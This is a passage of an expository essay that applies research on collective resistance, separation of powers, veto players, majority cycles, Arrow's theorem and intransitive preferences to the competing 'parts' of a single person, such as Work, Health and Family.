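| Random, eight on average | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| Fifty rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

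With these payoffs, the responders can protect each other in equilibrium if their discount factor is at least 1/4. When a die roll decided whether a group continued, the group had a 7/8 chance of playing another round, which works like a discount factor of 0.875, so this equilibrium was possible. Without messages, few of these groups reached it, and leaders still committed a breach in 88 percent of rounds.

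One reason is that repetition also helps the leader. In the eight-round groups, when only the bystander resisted in the first round, the leader made that bystander the next victim in 8 of 9 cases. Cason and Mui then ran sessions in which they shuffled the responders' labels every round, so the leader could not tell who had resisted. Bystander resistance rose from 12.8 to 30.2 percent, and joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent. Weingast's analysis included the groups' threats against the ruler but not the ruler's threats against a group that helps another.

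The bystander's message mattered most. When both responders said they would resist, they defeated the breach in 48 to 70 percent of cases, depending on how long groups stayed together. When only the victim said so, they succeeded in fewer than 4 percent. This makes sense because the victim is expected to want resistance, while the bystander's intentions are uncertain.

The figures for one-round groups come from an earlier experiment, Cason and Mui's *Communication and Coordination in the Laboratory Collective Resistance Game* (2007). A bystander who cared only about money would never resist in a single round, whatever anyone said. Some bystanders resisted anyway, apparently because they disliked what the leader was doing, and messages helped them find partners who would act with them.

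In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (2015), Cason and Mui report that joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 percent when responders could write to each other in their own words instead of choosing between two fixed messages. In another experiment, they replaced each player with a small group that decided together. Breaches and resistance were as common among groups as among individuals, which is mildly encouraging for applying the results to players that themselves have parts.

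Retaliation can also backfire. *The Punisher's Dilemma* (De Mesquita, Myatt and colleagues, 2023) shows in a mathematical model that harsher punishments sometimes bring more people out to protest. If punishing a large crowd harshly also harms the government, people may expect it to give in once the crowd is big enough, and so be more willing to join. Cason and Mui's leaders did not face this problem, since they lost nothing extra by targeting a different responder.

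### When the bystanders are the ruler's supporters

Voting against a politician is safer than rebelling, so voters might defend the rules more readily than the participants in these experiments did. Graham and Svolik (2020) tested this in *Democracy in America*, using a nationally representative sample of 1,691 Americans surveyed in August and September 2018. Each respondent made 16 choices between two imaginary candidates for a state legislature. The researchers randomly varied the candidates' party, policies and personal details. In some pairs, one candidate also held an undemocratic position, such as wanting the governor to ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed.

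Such a position reduced a candidate's vote share by 11.7 percentage points on average, from 50.0 to 38.3 percent. The loss was only 3.5 points when the candidates combined party and policy in the ways usual in real elections. About 13 percent of respondents punished a candidate of their own party when doing so meant voting for the other party. Voters who saw little difference between the candidates' policies were much more willing to punish a candidate than those who strongly preferred one candidate's policies.

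In a survey one to three weeks earlier, the great majority of the same people had correctly identified the practices as undemocratic, so ignorance doesn't explain these results. They agreed on the rule and could see the breach, but enforcing the rule meant giving up policies they wanted. A candidate's supporters are in the merchants' position because they share in what the candidate gains. Both Democrats and Republicans punished the other party's candidates more severely than their own.

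Graham and Svolik found a similar pattern in a real election. The day before Montana's 2017 special election to the House of Representatives, one of the main candidates assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by post, so the researchers could compare their votes with those cast in the same precincts on election day. Only politically moderate precincts turned against the candidate. Losing a few points can change the result of a close race, but not of one that a party would win by twenty.

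### What a bystander inside a person could do

Suppose that Work runs the person's timetable and takes Family's evenings, but leaves Health its eight hours of sleep. Health, the bystander, has a reason to defend Family if it expects Work to take its sleep next, but it must first notice that Family has lost its evenings. The weekly review described earlier could reveal this, but Work might quietly take the time set aside for it. The person can therefore borrow from Fearon and treat a missed review as a breach in itself. Anyone can tell whether Sunday's review took place, even when it is arguable whether Work was fair to Family that week.

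The parts also need to agree on what counts as breaking the rule, so "leave the desk by six" works better than "be home at a reasonable hour", which invites the same quarrels as the "evil customs" of 1215. The rule must also leave Work enough time to make keeping it worthwhile. If it allowed Work only ten hours a week, Work might prefer a permanent fight to an agreement.

Even if Health accepts the rule and sees Work break it, Health needs something to withhold that Work would miss. Leeson and Suarez doubt that citizens can discipline a ruler by refusing to deal with him, since most of them cannot leave the country. The parts of a person cannot leave either. But *Endogenous Enforcement Institutions* (Aldashev and Zanarone, 2014) describes subjects who can punish a ruler without leaving. If he takes more than the agreed tax, they all permanently reduce their output, and he loses future revenue.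 Work depends on a rested body much as the ruler depends on his subjects' output.

Fatigue follows lost sleep but not missed dinners, so by default Health penalizes Work only for harm to Health. A rule could extend the penalty to missed dinners. For example, if the person misses a family dinner without good reason, there is no work after nine for the following week. Health gains sleep from this penalty, so it no longer loses anything by defending Family and doesn't have to be patient to do it. In effect, the rule rewards Health, the bystander, for resisting, just as the ruler in the game pays the merchants to stay out.

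It may also help to listen for an objection from a part that has lost nothing. Family will complain about a missed dinner whatever the reason, so its complaint reveals little about whether any part will act. If the person notices that the late evening also seems wrong from Health's point of view, the two parts have a better chance of stopping the next late evening.

Giving the parts this much power is also risky. De Figueiredo and Weingast (1997), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, point out that a federation can fail because the central government overwhelms the member states or because the states undermine it by not doing their share. Health and Family could likewise each rely on the other to restrain Work, or restrain it so much that the person loses the job that supports all three. And once Health gets a week of early nights for every missed dinner, it has a reason to reject even a good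 excuse.

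## Dividing power among branches and veto holders

One way to keep a part like Health from abusing its power to punish is to give each part only some of the powers of government. James Madison defended this idea, the separation of powers, in newspaper essays of 1788 urging New Yorkers to ratify the United States Constitution. He did not expect written limits alone to keep officials within their powers.

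### Parchment barriers

Most of the American states had constitutions that set limits on each branch of government. Madison, in *Federalist No. 48*, called such limits "parchment barriers" and described how they had failed in two states. Virginia's constitution barred anyone from exercising the powers of more than one branch at the same time. But the governor and the judges depended on the legislature for their pay, and some of them for their jobs. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, complained that the legislature decided cases that belonged to the courts and routinely directed the executive. He wrote that "one hundred and seventy-three despots would surely be as oppressive as one," even though the voters had elected these legislators.

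In Pennsylvania, a Council of Censors met in 1783 and 1784 to check whether each branch had kept to the constitution. It found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing them for the public to read, had changed judges' salaries that the constitution fixed, and had taken cases away from the courts.

Madison feared the legislature more than the other branches. It controlled other officials' pay, and because its powers had the vaguest limits, it could hide an encroachment in a complicated law. Clear rules of the kind Weingast recommends help people recognize a breach, but someone must still be willing and able to stop it.

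Five days later, in *The Federalist 51*, Madison proposed giving the holders of each office the "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. The means are powers over other offices, such as a veto on new laws, so the branches have to overlap a little. The motive is the official's ambition, since a senator who enjoys power has a selfish reason to defend the powers of the Senate. For this to work, officials should owe neither their appointment nor their pay to the people they may have to resist. Madison made an exception for the appointment of judges, because they need special qualifications and, with permanent tenure, soon stop feeling dependent on whoever chose them.

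He also thought the legislature was so strong that it should be split into two chambers, and the executive so weak that it needed reinforcement. But he doubted that the president should have an absolute veto, because a president might be too timid to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in a crisis. The Constitution instead lets two-thirds of both chambers override a veto, so a president needs allies in at least one chamber to block a popular bill.

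### Two bodies and one budget

Ambitious officials will not check each other if they can all gain at the public's expense. *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) models this problem with selfish politicians who control public money and voters who can only re-elect or dismiss them.

In a simplified version, a single ruler with a discount factor of 0.8 can raise 100 a year in taxes. As in Fearon's model, he will take everything and lose office unless the voters let him keep enough each year. Taking *r* every year is worth *r*/(1 − 0.8), or 5*r*, to him, so the voters have to let him take at least 20 a year to match the 100 he could take at once.

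Now suppose a president and a parliament can both spend from the same budget without each other's consent. If each normally takes *r*, either could take the remaining 100 − *r* as well. To prevent this, 5*r* must be at least 100 − *r*, so each must get at least 16.7. The voters then lose 33.3 a year instead of 20. *Separation of Powers and Accountability* (1996) had warned that badly designed separation creates a "common pool" problem of this kind.

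The result changes if the president sets the total budget, parliament proposes how to divide it, and the division needs the president's approval. Suppose public services cost 40, and the president gets a salary of 2 but no share of anything parliament diverts. If he let the total rise to 100, parliament would divert the excess and the voters would dismiss him. So he limits the total to the cost of services and salaries, and he vetoes any division that takes money from the services.

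Both conditions are necessary. A president who received a share of the diverted money would want a larger total, and without his veto parliament could take the 40 meant for services. The arrangement also fails if the two collude, because they would then behave like the single ruler. The president's future salary is worth 2 × 0.8/0.2 = 8 to him today, so a secret payment of 9 would buy his consent to almost anything, and parliament could easily afford it.

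Persson and his colleagues add that separating powers can help voters learn what politicians know. If the president would lose by accepting an inflated estimate of what services cost, he has a reason to expose it.

### A throne worth fighting for

Hobbes thought that dividing power led to civil war. In *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers*, Li, Roland and Xie (2023) argue that concentrated power can cause war too, because people will fight over the power to persecute others.

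Their model has a king and a council whose ordinary members each own an asset that pays a yearly income. At the start of the year, any member can challenge the king. A fight destroys the assets of everyone who takes part. The winner becomes king and the losers drop out. The king then decides how many members to persecute, and chance determines which ones. If the council does not block the plan, he expels the victims and sells their assets. Newcomers fill the empty seats.

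Members vote against a plan only if their own names are on it. If blocking a plan takes *e* votes, the king can persecute at most *e* − 1 people. In a council of five that includes the king, requiring three votes to block a plan lets him persecute two members every year.

Suppose each asset pays 1 a year, members have a discount factor of 0.9, everyone who fights has an equal chance of winning, and the king gets *L* for each asset he seizes. If everyone fights every year and the king can persecute two members, fighting is worth

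0.2 × 2*L*/(1 − 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.49*L*.

The 0.2 is the chance of winning, and the denominator accounts for the chance of winning again in later years. A member who stays out this year has a 50% chance of escaping persecution. If he escapes, he collects 1 and can fight next year, so staying out is worth 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.49*L*), or 0.5 + 0.22*L*. Fighting is better if *L* is more than about 1.9. The same calculation gives the thresholds for the other rules.

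| Votes needed to block | Members persecuted each year | Everyone fights if each seized asset brings more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | never |
| 2 | 1 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 5 (dictatorship) | 4 | 0 |

Below these figures, some members may still challenge the king, but a fight involving everyone is no longer an equilibrium. If the assets are valuable enough, every rule short of unanimity leads to a yearly war of all against all. Unanimity prevents this war because each member can veto his own persecution, so the king gains nothing from the throne. Li and colleagues describe war under the other rules as a risk rather than a certainty.

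This result comes from the value of the assets, not the members' patience. In an earlier version of the paper, Li, Roland and Xie (2022) note that more patient members are less eager to fight, because they care more about surviving to the next year.

Li and colleagues test institutions under deliberately harsh assumptions. In their model, the king cannot promise to spare people who stay out of the fight, and nobody rewards or punishes anyone for past behaviour. This rules out both Myerson's court and the merchants' defence of the farmers. A group whose members can make credible promises may be able to keep the peace with a weaker rule.

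They find some support in anthropological work by Karl Widerquist and Grant McCall. Hunter-gatherer bands try to stop anyone from dominating the rest, and their violence does not escalate into a war of all against all, whereas early states and empires were exceptionally violent. The veto in the model covers only persecution. Li and colleagues compare it to an individual right, which is much narrower than a power to block any decision.

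### Who proposes the rules

Li and colleagues then let the council change its voting rule at the end of each year. The outcome depends on who may propose the change.

Suppose each seized asset brings 5 in the council where blocking requires three votes. For an ordinary member, the coming years of fighting are worth 2.4 under this rule and 4.9 under dictatorship, where the winner can persecute twice as many people. Unanimity would be worth 10, the value of a safe income of 1 a year. But the fight that put the king on the throne destroyed his own asset, so unanimity would leave him with nothing, and he proposes dictatorship. The other members would all prefer unanimity, but nobody proposes it. They vote for dictatorship because they expect to fight next year anyway and would rather fight for a bigger prize.

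If an ordinary member makes the proposals, the council moves to a unanimity rule instead. Once the council has that rule, it keeps it no matter who proposes changes, because every member would vote against giving it up.

Control over proposals also matters in an emergency. A council that makes the proposals can safely lend the king extra power, because it can restore its vetoes afterwards. If the king makes the proposals, the council has good reason to refuse, because he may turn a temporary increase into dictatorship.

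Li and colleagues illustrate this with Florence and Venice, two medieval republics with elaborate checks on their governments. In Florence, the chief executive body drafted the laws, and the legislative councils could only discuss and vote on them. In an emergency, a general assembly had to set up a special commission. The republic used such commissions more often as it drifted toward personal rule around 1400, and the Medici family eventually dominated it. In Venice, six senior ministers took weekly turns preparing the government's business, while the doge, the head of state, only presided. A smaller council could act quickly and in secret when necessary. Venice kept the same constitution for about 500 years, until an invader ended the republic in 1797.

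The comparison fits the theory only loosely. Ministers rather than ordinary legislators set the agenda in Venice, and the two cities differed in many other ways, including Venice's easily defended position in a lagoon. Jefferson had also cited Venice, but as proof that many rulers can be as oppressive as one. Jefferson and Li and colleagues could both be right, because checks among the nobles may have protected them from one another without helping the rest of the population.

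### Judges who cannot become kings

A council that doesn't require unanimity might still keep the peace if judges can block persecution. Li and colleagues assume that the king can bribe the judges with part of what he seizes, so they ask when the bribes would cost him too much.

Suppose any five of nine judges can block a plan, so the king needs five on his side. Two of them expect to join the council later, which would give them a chance at the throne. They care less about their present assets, so he can buy their votes cheaply. He still needs three of the others.

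These three will demand compensation if persecution harms them. In the model, each persecution reduces the income of every other member of the elite by a share *c*, which measures how closely their fortunes are connected. For each victim, the king gets half the value of an asset and must pay each of the three judges *c* times the asset's full value. He cannot afford this if 3*c* is at least one half, so the judges keep the peace if *c* is at least one sixth. If four judges expected to join the council, he would need to pay only one of the others, and *c* would have to be at least one half to keep the peace.

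So the judges must have enough in common with the victims, and enough of them must have no prospect of joining the council. This protection is also fragile, because in the model a single fight or persecution permanently breaks the connections within the elite. After that, the judges lose nothing by approving further persecution, and the war of all against all becomes possible again.

Li and colleagues think this helps explain why England's civil wars ended. From 1499, the crown could try nobles before a special court. It chose the court's members, who might hope for high office. The court acquitted only four of the 20 nobles it tried by 1686. A law of 1695 required the crown to summon all the peers to treason trials, including many with little interest in politics, and a law of 1701 secured the tenure of judges. Meanwhile, trade and finance had tied the fortunes of the rich more closely together.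 Apart from the Jacobite risings, England was peaceful from then on. But Parliament had also gained much more power over the king after 1688, so it is hard to say how much of the peace was due to the judges.

### The price of consent

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and Alan Hamlin argued in *A Revisionist View of the Separation of Powers* (1994) that dividing power can leave citizens worse off. Suppose, for example, that a toll road costs nothing to run and the number of trips people make is 12 minus the toll. A single toll-taker charges 6 and earns 36 from six trips.

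Suppose the same road has two toll-takers, each able to stop traffic. If one charges 4, the other does best by charging 4 as well. The full toll rises to 8, and people make only four trips. Each toll-taker earns 16, and their combined 32 is less than the single toll-taker earned. Travellers pay more and the toll-takers earn less because each ignores the income that its toll costs the other. With five toll-takers, each would charge 2, for a total of 10, and people would make only two trips.

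Requiring the consent of several offices is like putting several toll-takers on one road. Putting them on separate roads between the same towns would have the opposite effect, because travellers would choose the cheaper road and competition would push the toll toward zero.

The president in the budget example avoids this problem because he gets no share of what parliament takes. If one toll-taker received a fixed salary, could reject any toll set by the other, and depended on the travellers for re-election, the toll would fall. The damage comes from giving a veto to someone who can demand something in return for not using it. For example, Work might agree to a holiday only if the laptop comes too, Health only if everyone is in bed by ten, and Family only if they spend half the time with relatives. Each condition is reasonable, but together they may make the holiday not worth taking.

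Vetoes also protect the status quo, whether or not it is good. If three offices each independently have an 80 percent chance of approving a useful reform, it passes about half the time. With five, it passes about a third of the time. Poland-Lithuania, which Li and colleagues class as a unanimity regime, was an extreme case. From the mid-seventeenth century, any member of its parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Many sessions ended this way in the eighteenth century, which helped leave the country too weak to stop its neighbours from dividing it among themselves between 1772 and 1795.

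### Parties and voters who undo the division

Madison expected officials to defend the powers of their own offices. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that political parties soon undermined this plan. A member of Congress whose re-election depends on a popular president of the same party has little reason to resist him, even when he takes power from Congress. The branches compete when different parties control them and tend to cooperate under a single party. On this view, formal separation matters less than whether officials have different interests, which was also the condition in the budget model. Levinson and Pildes therefore consider giving powers to the opposition party, such as the right to start investigations.

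Voters sometimes remove checks on purpose. In 1999, 72 percent of voters in a Venezuelan plebiscite supported a constitution that replaced the two legislative chambers with one and gave some legislative powers to the president, as Forteza and Pereyra (2017) report. Similar reforms won 64 percent of the vote in Ecuador in 2008 and 61 percent in Bolivia in 2009.

*Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Ragnar Torvik, 2013) offers an explanation. Checks make it harder for a president to enrich himself, but a president who earns little from his office is cheaper to bribe, so a rich minority may buy policies that hurt everyone else. If voters would lose 5 to an unchecked president's greed and 8 to policies the rich buy from a checked one, they would do better to remove the checks. Voters are most likely to gain from removing them where the rich are well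 organized and have few other ways to get what they want. The theory doesn't require voters to be ignorant or deceived, although some of those who voted for the new constitutions may simply have liked the presidents who proposed them.

### Proposing, acting and judging inside a person

In Korsgaard's constitutional model, the parts hold separate offices and reason rules. A person could instead divide government among the parts so that none of them rules. Family might draft the plan for the week, Work might carry it out, since many of the week's choices arise at work, and Health might judge afterwards whether anyone had broken it. Designers of AI systems have begun to use similar schemes. In *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), AI agents write rules, conventional software carries them out, and humans judge the results. The paper sets out an experiment to test whether 50 to 1,000 agents, each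 answerable to a human owner, would cooperate when sharing a limited pool of resources.

Writing this division of labour in a diary would be another parchment barrier. The parts need powers that match their motives. Work could stretch the parts' shared 60 hours a week by cutting into sleep. Health loses from every hour added, so Health is a good choice to set the total, which the others would then divide. But Work and Health might collude like the president and parliament. Work could get Health's consent to a late night by promising a long sleep on Saturday morning, when the person would otherwise be with Family.

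The counterpart of persecution would be a plan that gives one part no time. If any two parts could impose such a plan on the third, each would have reason to fight for control of the timetable, if only to protect itself. Guaranteeing each part at least six hours a week, which it could lose only with its own consent, would make that control less valuable. Each part could veto only cuts to its own six hours, so Work couldn't use its veto to block a trip to the hospital.

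The part in control should not also propose changes to the rules. To someone still working at nine on a Thursday evening, a rule allowing late nights until the end of the quarter may seem sensible. If the rules can change only at the Sunday review, and only on a proposal from Health or Family, the person can work late during a real crisis with less risk that late nights will become permanent.

Choosing a judge is harder. A judge with no stake in the outcome has no reason to make the effort, but one who gains from convictions cannot be fair. Under the earlier rule about missed dinners, Health gained from finding Work guilty. The judges in Li and colleagues' model are harmed by persecution but cannot take the king's place. Health would be in a similar position if missed dinners left the person too upset to sleep well, and if Family received the evenings that Work had to give up.

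Separate jobs also help little if the same motive controls all of them, much as one party can control every branch of a government. In a month when a person is afraid of being fired, that fear may shape the plan, keep them at the desk and make every excuse seem convincing afterwards.

Madison also thought that a large republic would be protected by having so many interests and religious sects that a majority could seldom agree to oppress the rest. He warned that Rhode Island on its own would be too small for this. A person made of Work, Health and Family lacks this safeguard too, because any two parts are a majority. The guaranteed minimums protect 18 of the 60 hours, but the parts still have to decide how to use the other 42.

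## Majority voting among subagents and the cycles it produces

The simplest way for Work, Health and Family to settle the other 42 hours is to vote. Between two plans, three voters always produce a winner unless one of them is indifferent. With a third plan they may not. Suppose each part just wants as many hours as it can get, and the person is considering these plans:

| Plan | Hours for Work | Hours for Health | Hours for Family |
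|---|---|---|---|
| x | 28 | 0 | 14 |
| y | 14 | 28 | 0 |
| z | 0 | 14 | 28 |

Work ranks the plans in the order x, y, z. Health ranks them y, z, x, and Family ranks them z, x, y. Work and Family therefore prefer x to y, Work and Health prefer y to z, and Health and Family prefer z to x. Each part's ranking is consistent, but when they vote, every plan loses to another by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described majority cycles like this in 1785.

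### Paying to go in a circle

Suppose the person has adopted z, and every change of plan takes half an hour of rearranging appointments. Someone suggests y, and Work and Health vote for it because each gains 14 hours. Then x comes up, and Work and Family vote for that. When z comes up again, Health and Family vote to go back to it, so the person has spent an hour and a half rearranging appointments and ended up with the original plan.

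*Sources of transitivity* (Muñoz, 2022) sets out the standard version of this argument, in which a trader charges the agent for each swap. Economists call this a money pump, and it is their main argument that rational preferences shouldn't form a cycle. A person can lose this way without a trader, just by reopening the timetable every evening.

The parts could protect themselves by looking ahead. If they hold y and know that z will be the last proposal, they can see that voting for x means ending up with z. Work and Health prefer y to z, so they refuse x and stop after a single change. This works only if they know which proposal will be last. Wentworth's unanimous committee doesn't need this foresight. It stays at z because moving to y would hurt Family and moving to x would hurt Health. Nobody can pump the committee, but it also can't leave whatever plan it started with.

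### How often majorities cycle

Three plans can be ranked in six ways, so three parts can have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. The cycle above occurs when one part ranks the plans x, y, z, another y, z, x, and the third z, x, y. The parts can hold those rankings in six ways, and six other combinations produce the reverse cycle. If every part ranked the plans at random, the chance of a cycle would be 12 in 216, or about 5.6 percent. The chance rises to about 8.8 percent with very many parts, and toward certainty as the number of plans grows.

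Grofman (1993), in *Public Choice, Civic Republicanism, and American Politics*, argues that such figures are misleading because real voters don't rank options at random. He and Scott Feld studied elections in which voters had to rank the candidates. Every election had a candidate who would have beaten each of the others one-on-one. In any election, at most 2 percent of the possible groups of three candidates formed a cycle.

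One explanation is that many voters see candidates as lying on a line from left to right. If all the voters agree on the line, and each likes candidates less the further they are from a favourite point, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. Similarly, if the parts disagreed only about bedtime, and Work wanted midnight, Family eleven and Health ten, eleven would win every vote.

Majority voting produces cycles when three parts divide a fixed number of hours and each wants more. Whatever the division, some part has hours that the other two could take and share, so every division loses to another one. The elections that Grofman studied are very different, so they offer little reassurance about this case.

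### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps the parts just need a better rule than majority voting. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any rule for combining rankings has to give up something that seems reasonable. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, state his conditions roughly as follows:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
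- If every part prefers one plan to another, so does the whole.
- The whole's preference between x and y depends only on how the parts rank x against y, and not on where they put z.
- No part is a dictator, whose preferences prevail whatever the others want.
- The resulting ranking is consistent, so if the whole prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z.

With at least two voters and three options, no rule meets all five.

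The plans in the table show why. Suppose a rule always follows Work and Health when they agree, so it puts y above z. If it also puts x above z, it sides with Work against Health and Family, which both prefer z. If it doesn't, it ranks x no higher than z, and z below y, so it must put y above x, siding with Health against Work and Family. The rest of the proof shows that a part that can prevail against both others on one pair of plans can do so on every pair, which makes it a dictator. If the rule doesn't always follow Work and Health when they agree, similar reasoning makes Family the dictator.

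Majority voting avoids dictatorship by giving up consistency. Under a points system, how the whole ranks two plans can instead depend on where its parts rank a third. Suppose each part gives 2 points to its favourite plan, 1 to the next and none to the last. The three plans tie with 3 points each. If Health now moves z from second place to last, x moves up to second and has 4 points, while y still has 3. The whole now prefers x to y, although no part has changed how it ranks those two.

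Livson and Prokopenko also prove a stronger result. Any rule that meets all the conditions except consistency will, for some combination of rankings, produce a cycle that includes every option. The agent then can't even identify a best plan and leave the others in a cycle. Grofman stresses, however, that the theorem shows what can go wrong, not how often it does.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) applies Arrow's theorem to the influences inside one person. It follows the economists Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause in interpreting a person ruled by a dictator among these influences as a fanatic. The paper treats the theorem as less shocking here than in politics, because people are known to break some of its conditions. For example, adding an irrelevant option to a menu can reverse someone's choice between the others. The philosopher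 Gregory Kavka likewise thought individual choice might be no less troubled than collective choice.

Its example of an inner cycle is someone choosing a holiday. A health-conscious identity prefers the beach to the mountains, an adventurous one prefers the mountains to a foreign city, and an intellectual one prefers the city to the beach. Unlike in the cycle among Work, Health and Family, no part is outvoted. Each comparison activates a different identity, and that identity decides. A person's preferences could therefore cycle without any inner voting, if the way a choice comes up determines which part makes it.

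### Who sets the agenda

A part that controls the order of proposals can exploit the instability. Suppose the 42 hours are split equally, 14 for each part, and Work makes all the proposals. Work can get almost all the hours in two majority votes. It first proposes 21 hours for itself, 21 for Family and none for Health, and Family votes in favour. It then proposes 40 hours for itself and one for each of the others. Health votes in favour because it gains an hour.

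In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved a more general result for options that differ along two or more dimensions, such as how much to spend on schools and how much on roads. Each voter is assumed to prefer options closer to their own ideal point. Unless the ideal points balance in a special way, a chain of majority votes can lead from any option to any other, including one that every voter dislikes. Someone who controls the agenda and knows the voters' preferences could in principle steer them to any option.

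This works only if the voters never look ahead. Family would reject the offer of 21 hours if it could see that Work's next proposal would leave it with one. Real committees also seem to behave better than the theorem suggests they might. Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott's *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978) describes experiments in which committees of five chose a point on a two-dimensional grid. Each member earned more money the closer the committee's choice was to a point assigned to that member. In some committees, one central point could beat every other in a majority vote, and the members usually ended up near it. Other committees had no such point, so the theory gave no reason to expect any particular outcome, but their choices still clustered near the middle.

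William Bianco and colleagues reanalysed these and similar experiments in 2006 and found that the great majority of outcomes fell in the *uncovered set*. An option belongs to this set if, for each alternative, it beats either that alternative or another option that does. When voters have ideal points on a grid, the set is usually fairly small and central. Grofman also expects most votes to end near the centre, even where a majority cycle includes every option.

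These results are reassuring about committees whose members can all make proposals and discuss them. They are less informative about a person in whom Work writes every draft of the timetable. It is also unclear what the centre would be when three parts divide 42 hours. An equal split is the obvious candidate, but any two parts can do better by splitting the third's hours between them. The equal split would last only as a focal point, with each part expecting that trying to take more would start another cycle.

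### Do individuals choose in cycles?

The economist and mathematician Kenneth May looked for cycles in individuals' preferences. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), he asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
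| y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

The three qualities rank the partners exactly as Work, Health and Family rank their plans. Seventeen students preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, as they would if they always picked the partner who was better on two of the three qualities. May concluded that people who judge by many criteria will often have circular preferences, and that no utility function can describe such preferences even approximately.

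Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, think the evidence for intransitive preferences is weak. They imagine a student who keeps offering his adviser a choice of two places to meet. Over the term, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. The student doubts her rationality, but she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place, so her ranking on any given day is consistent.

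To separate changing preferences from circular ones, Regenwetter and colleagues use an inequality. Write P(x, y) for how often someone chooses x over y. If the person has a consistent ranking at every moment, even one that varies from day to day, then for any three options

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

The adviser just passes, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the maximum allowed. Another adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library 90 percent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 percent of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70 percent of the time. He looks more consistent but fails, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1.

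Regenwetter and colleagues applied tests of this kind to 107 sets of choices pooled across participants, including May's. Only four showed statistically significant violations of the model, no more than one would expect by chance. In data from a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky, they found a significant violation by one of eight participants, although Tversky had picked people who seemed prone to cycles. They then ran their own experiment with 18 people, who chose 20 times between each pair of gambles in three different sets. Only one person failed the test, in two of the sets.

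This weakens May's conclusion, since a student might have cared most about looks when comparing one pair and about money when comparing another. It doesn't prove that his students had consistent rankings, and Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that some mixture of circular preferences might fit the same data. *Transitive mate preferences*, a more recent study by Wang, He and He, returned to May's subject by having participants choose repeatedly between potential romantic partners. It found that models with consistent preferences explained the choices better than models that allow cycles.

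Cycles do appear when researchers design the options to produce them. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, report that a cycle can be the most common pattern in choices between certain lotteries, even after allowing for inconsistent moods and mistakes. The lotteries exploit a paradox that also arises with dice. Consider three dice:

- A has the faces 6, 6, 6, 2, 2, 2.
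- B has the faces 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2.
- C has the faces 6, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3.

A beats B more often than it loses, B does the same against C, and C does the same against A. Someone who always backs the likelier winner therefore has a good reason to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

For an agent made of parts, the adviser's case matters as much as a true cycle. If the parts took turns running the person, one day each, the person would pass the test of Regenwetter and colleagues, since a single consistent ranking would govern each day. But a trader who knew the schedule could trade the person's z for y on Work's day, y for x on Family's day, and x for z on Health's day. The person would pay for three trades and end up with the original plan.

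### Should values vote?

Counting the criteria that favor each option may not be a good way to choose, even if people can do it. Muñoz gives the example of judging three philosophers by the depth, elegance and funniness of their work.

| Philosopher | Depth | Elegance | Funniness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Ellie | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Fumi | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Majority rule ranks Dina above Ellie, Ellie above Fumi, and Fumi above Dina. Adding the scores instead ranks Dina first with 11, Ellie second with 7, and Fumi third with 3. Muñoz finds majority rule implausible for values because it ignores how much better one option is than another. For example, Fumi's work is better than Dina's by a single point in two ways but far worse in the third.

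A majority vote among subagents also ignores how much each one has at stake. If Work and Family each slightly prefer a late night, they can outvote Health even when the person is close to collapse. A system that took these stakes into account would avoid this, but it would need a common scale for comparing what the parts want.

Two criteria can also be enough to make a person's preferences cyclic. Muñoz discusses a choice the philosopher Larry Temkin faced when fitting out a new house. A basic fireplace seemed worth its price of just over $800, and a better one seemed worth another $300. But spending $1,100 on a fireplace seemed absurd, so he preferred none to the better one. He chose by comfort when the price difference was modest and by cost when it was large. Two subagents could produce the same pattern if one usually decided and the other overrode it only when the stakes were high enough.

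### Majorities that contradict themselves

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, shows that majority voting can give inconsistent results even when every question has a yes-or-no answer, if the questions are connected. Hobbes's reasoning that opposing votes in an assembly cancel out and leave one voice had seemed safe for yes-or-no questions.

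Suppose the person gets an urgent message from the office at six on Thursday, and the parts vote on three statements.

| | The deadline is real | If the deadline is real, the person should stay late | The person should stay late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Health | Yes | No | No |
| Family | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each part's answers are consistent. Health believes in the deadline but doesn't think it justifies a late night. Family would accept a late night for a real deadline but thinks this one is invented. Yet the majority holds that the deadline is real, that a real deadline means staying late, and that the person should go home.

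List and Pettit proved that other voting rules can't solve this in general. When statements are connected as they are here, no rule can simultaneously accept any combination of consistent opinions, always produce a complete and consistent set of answers, give every member equal weight, and treat every statement the same way.

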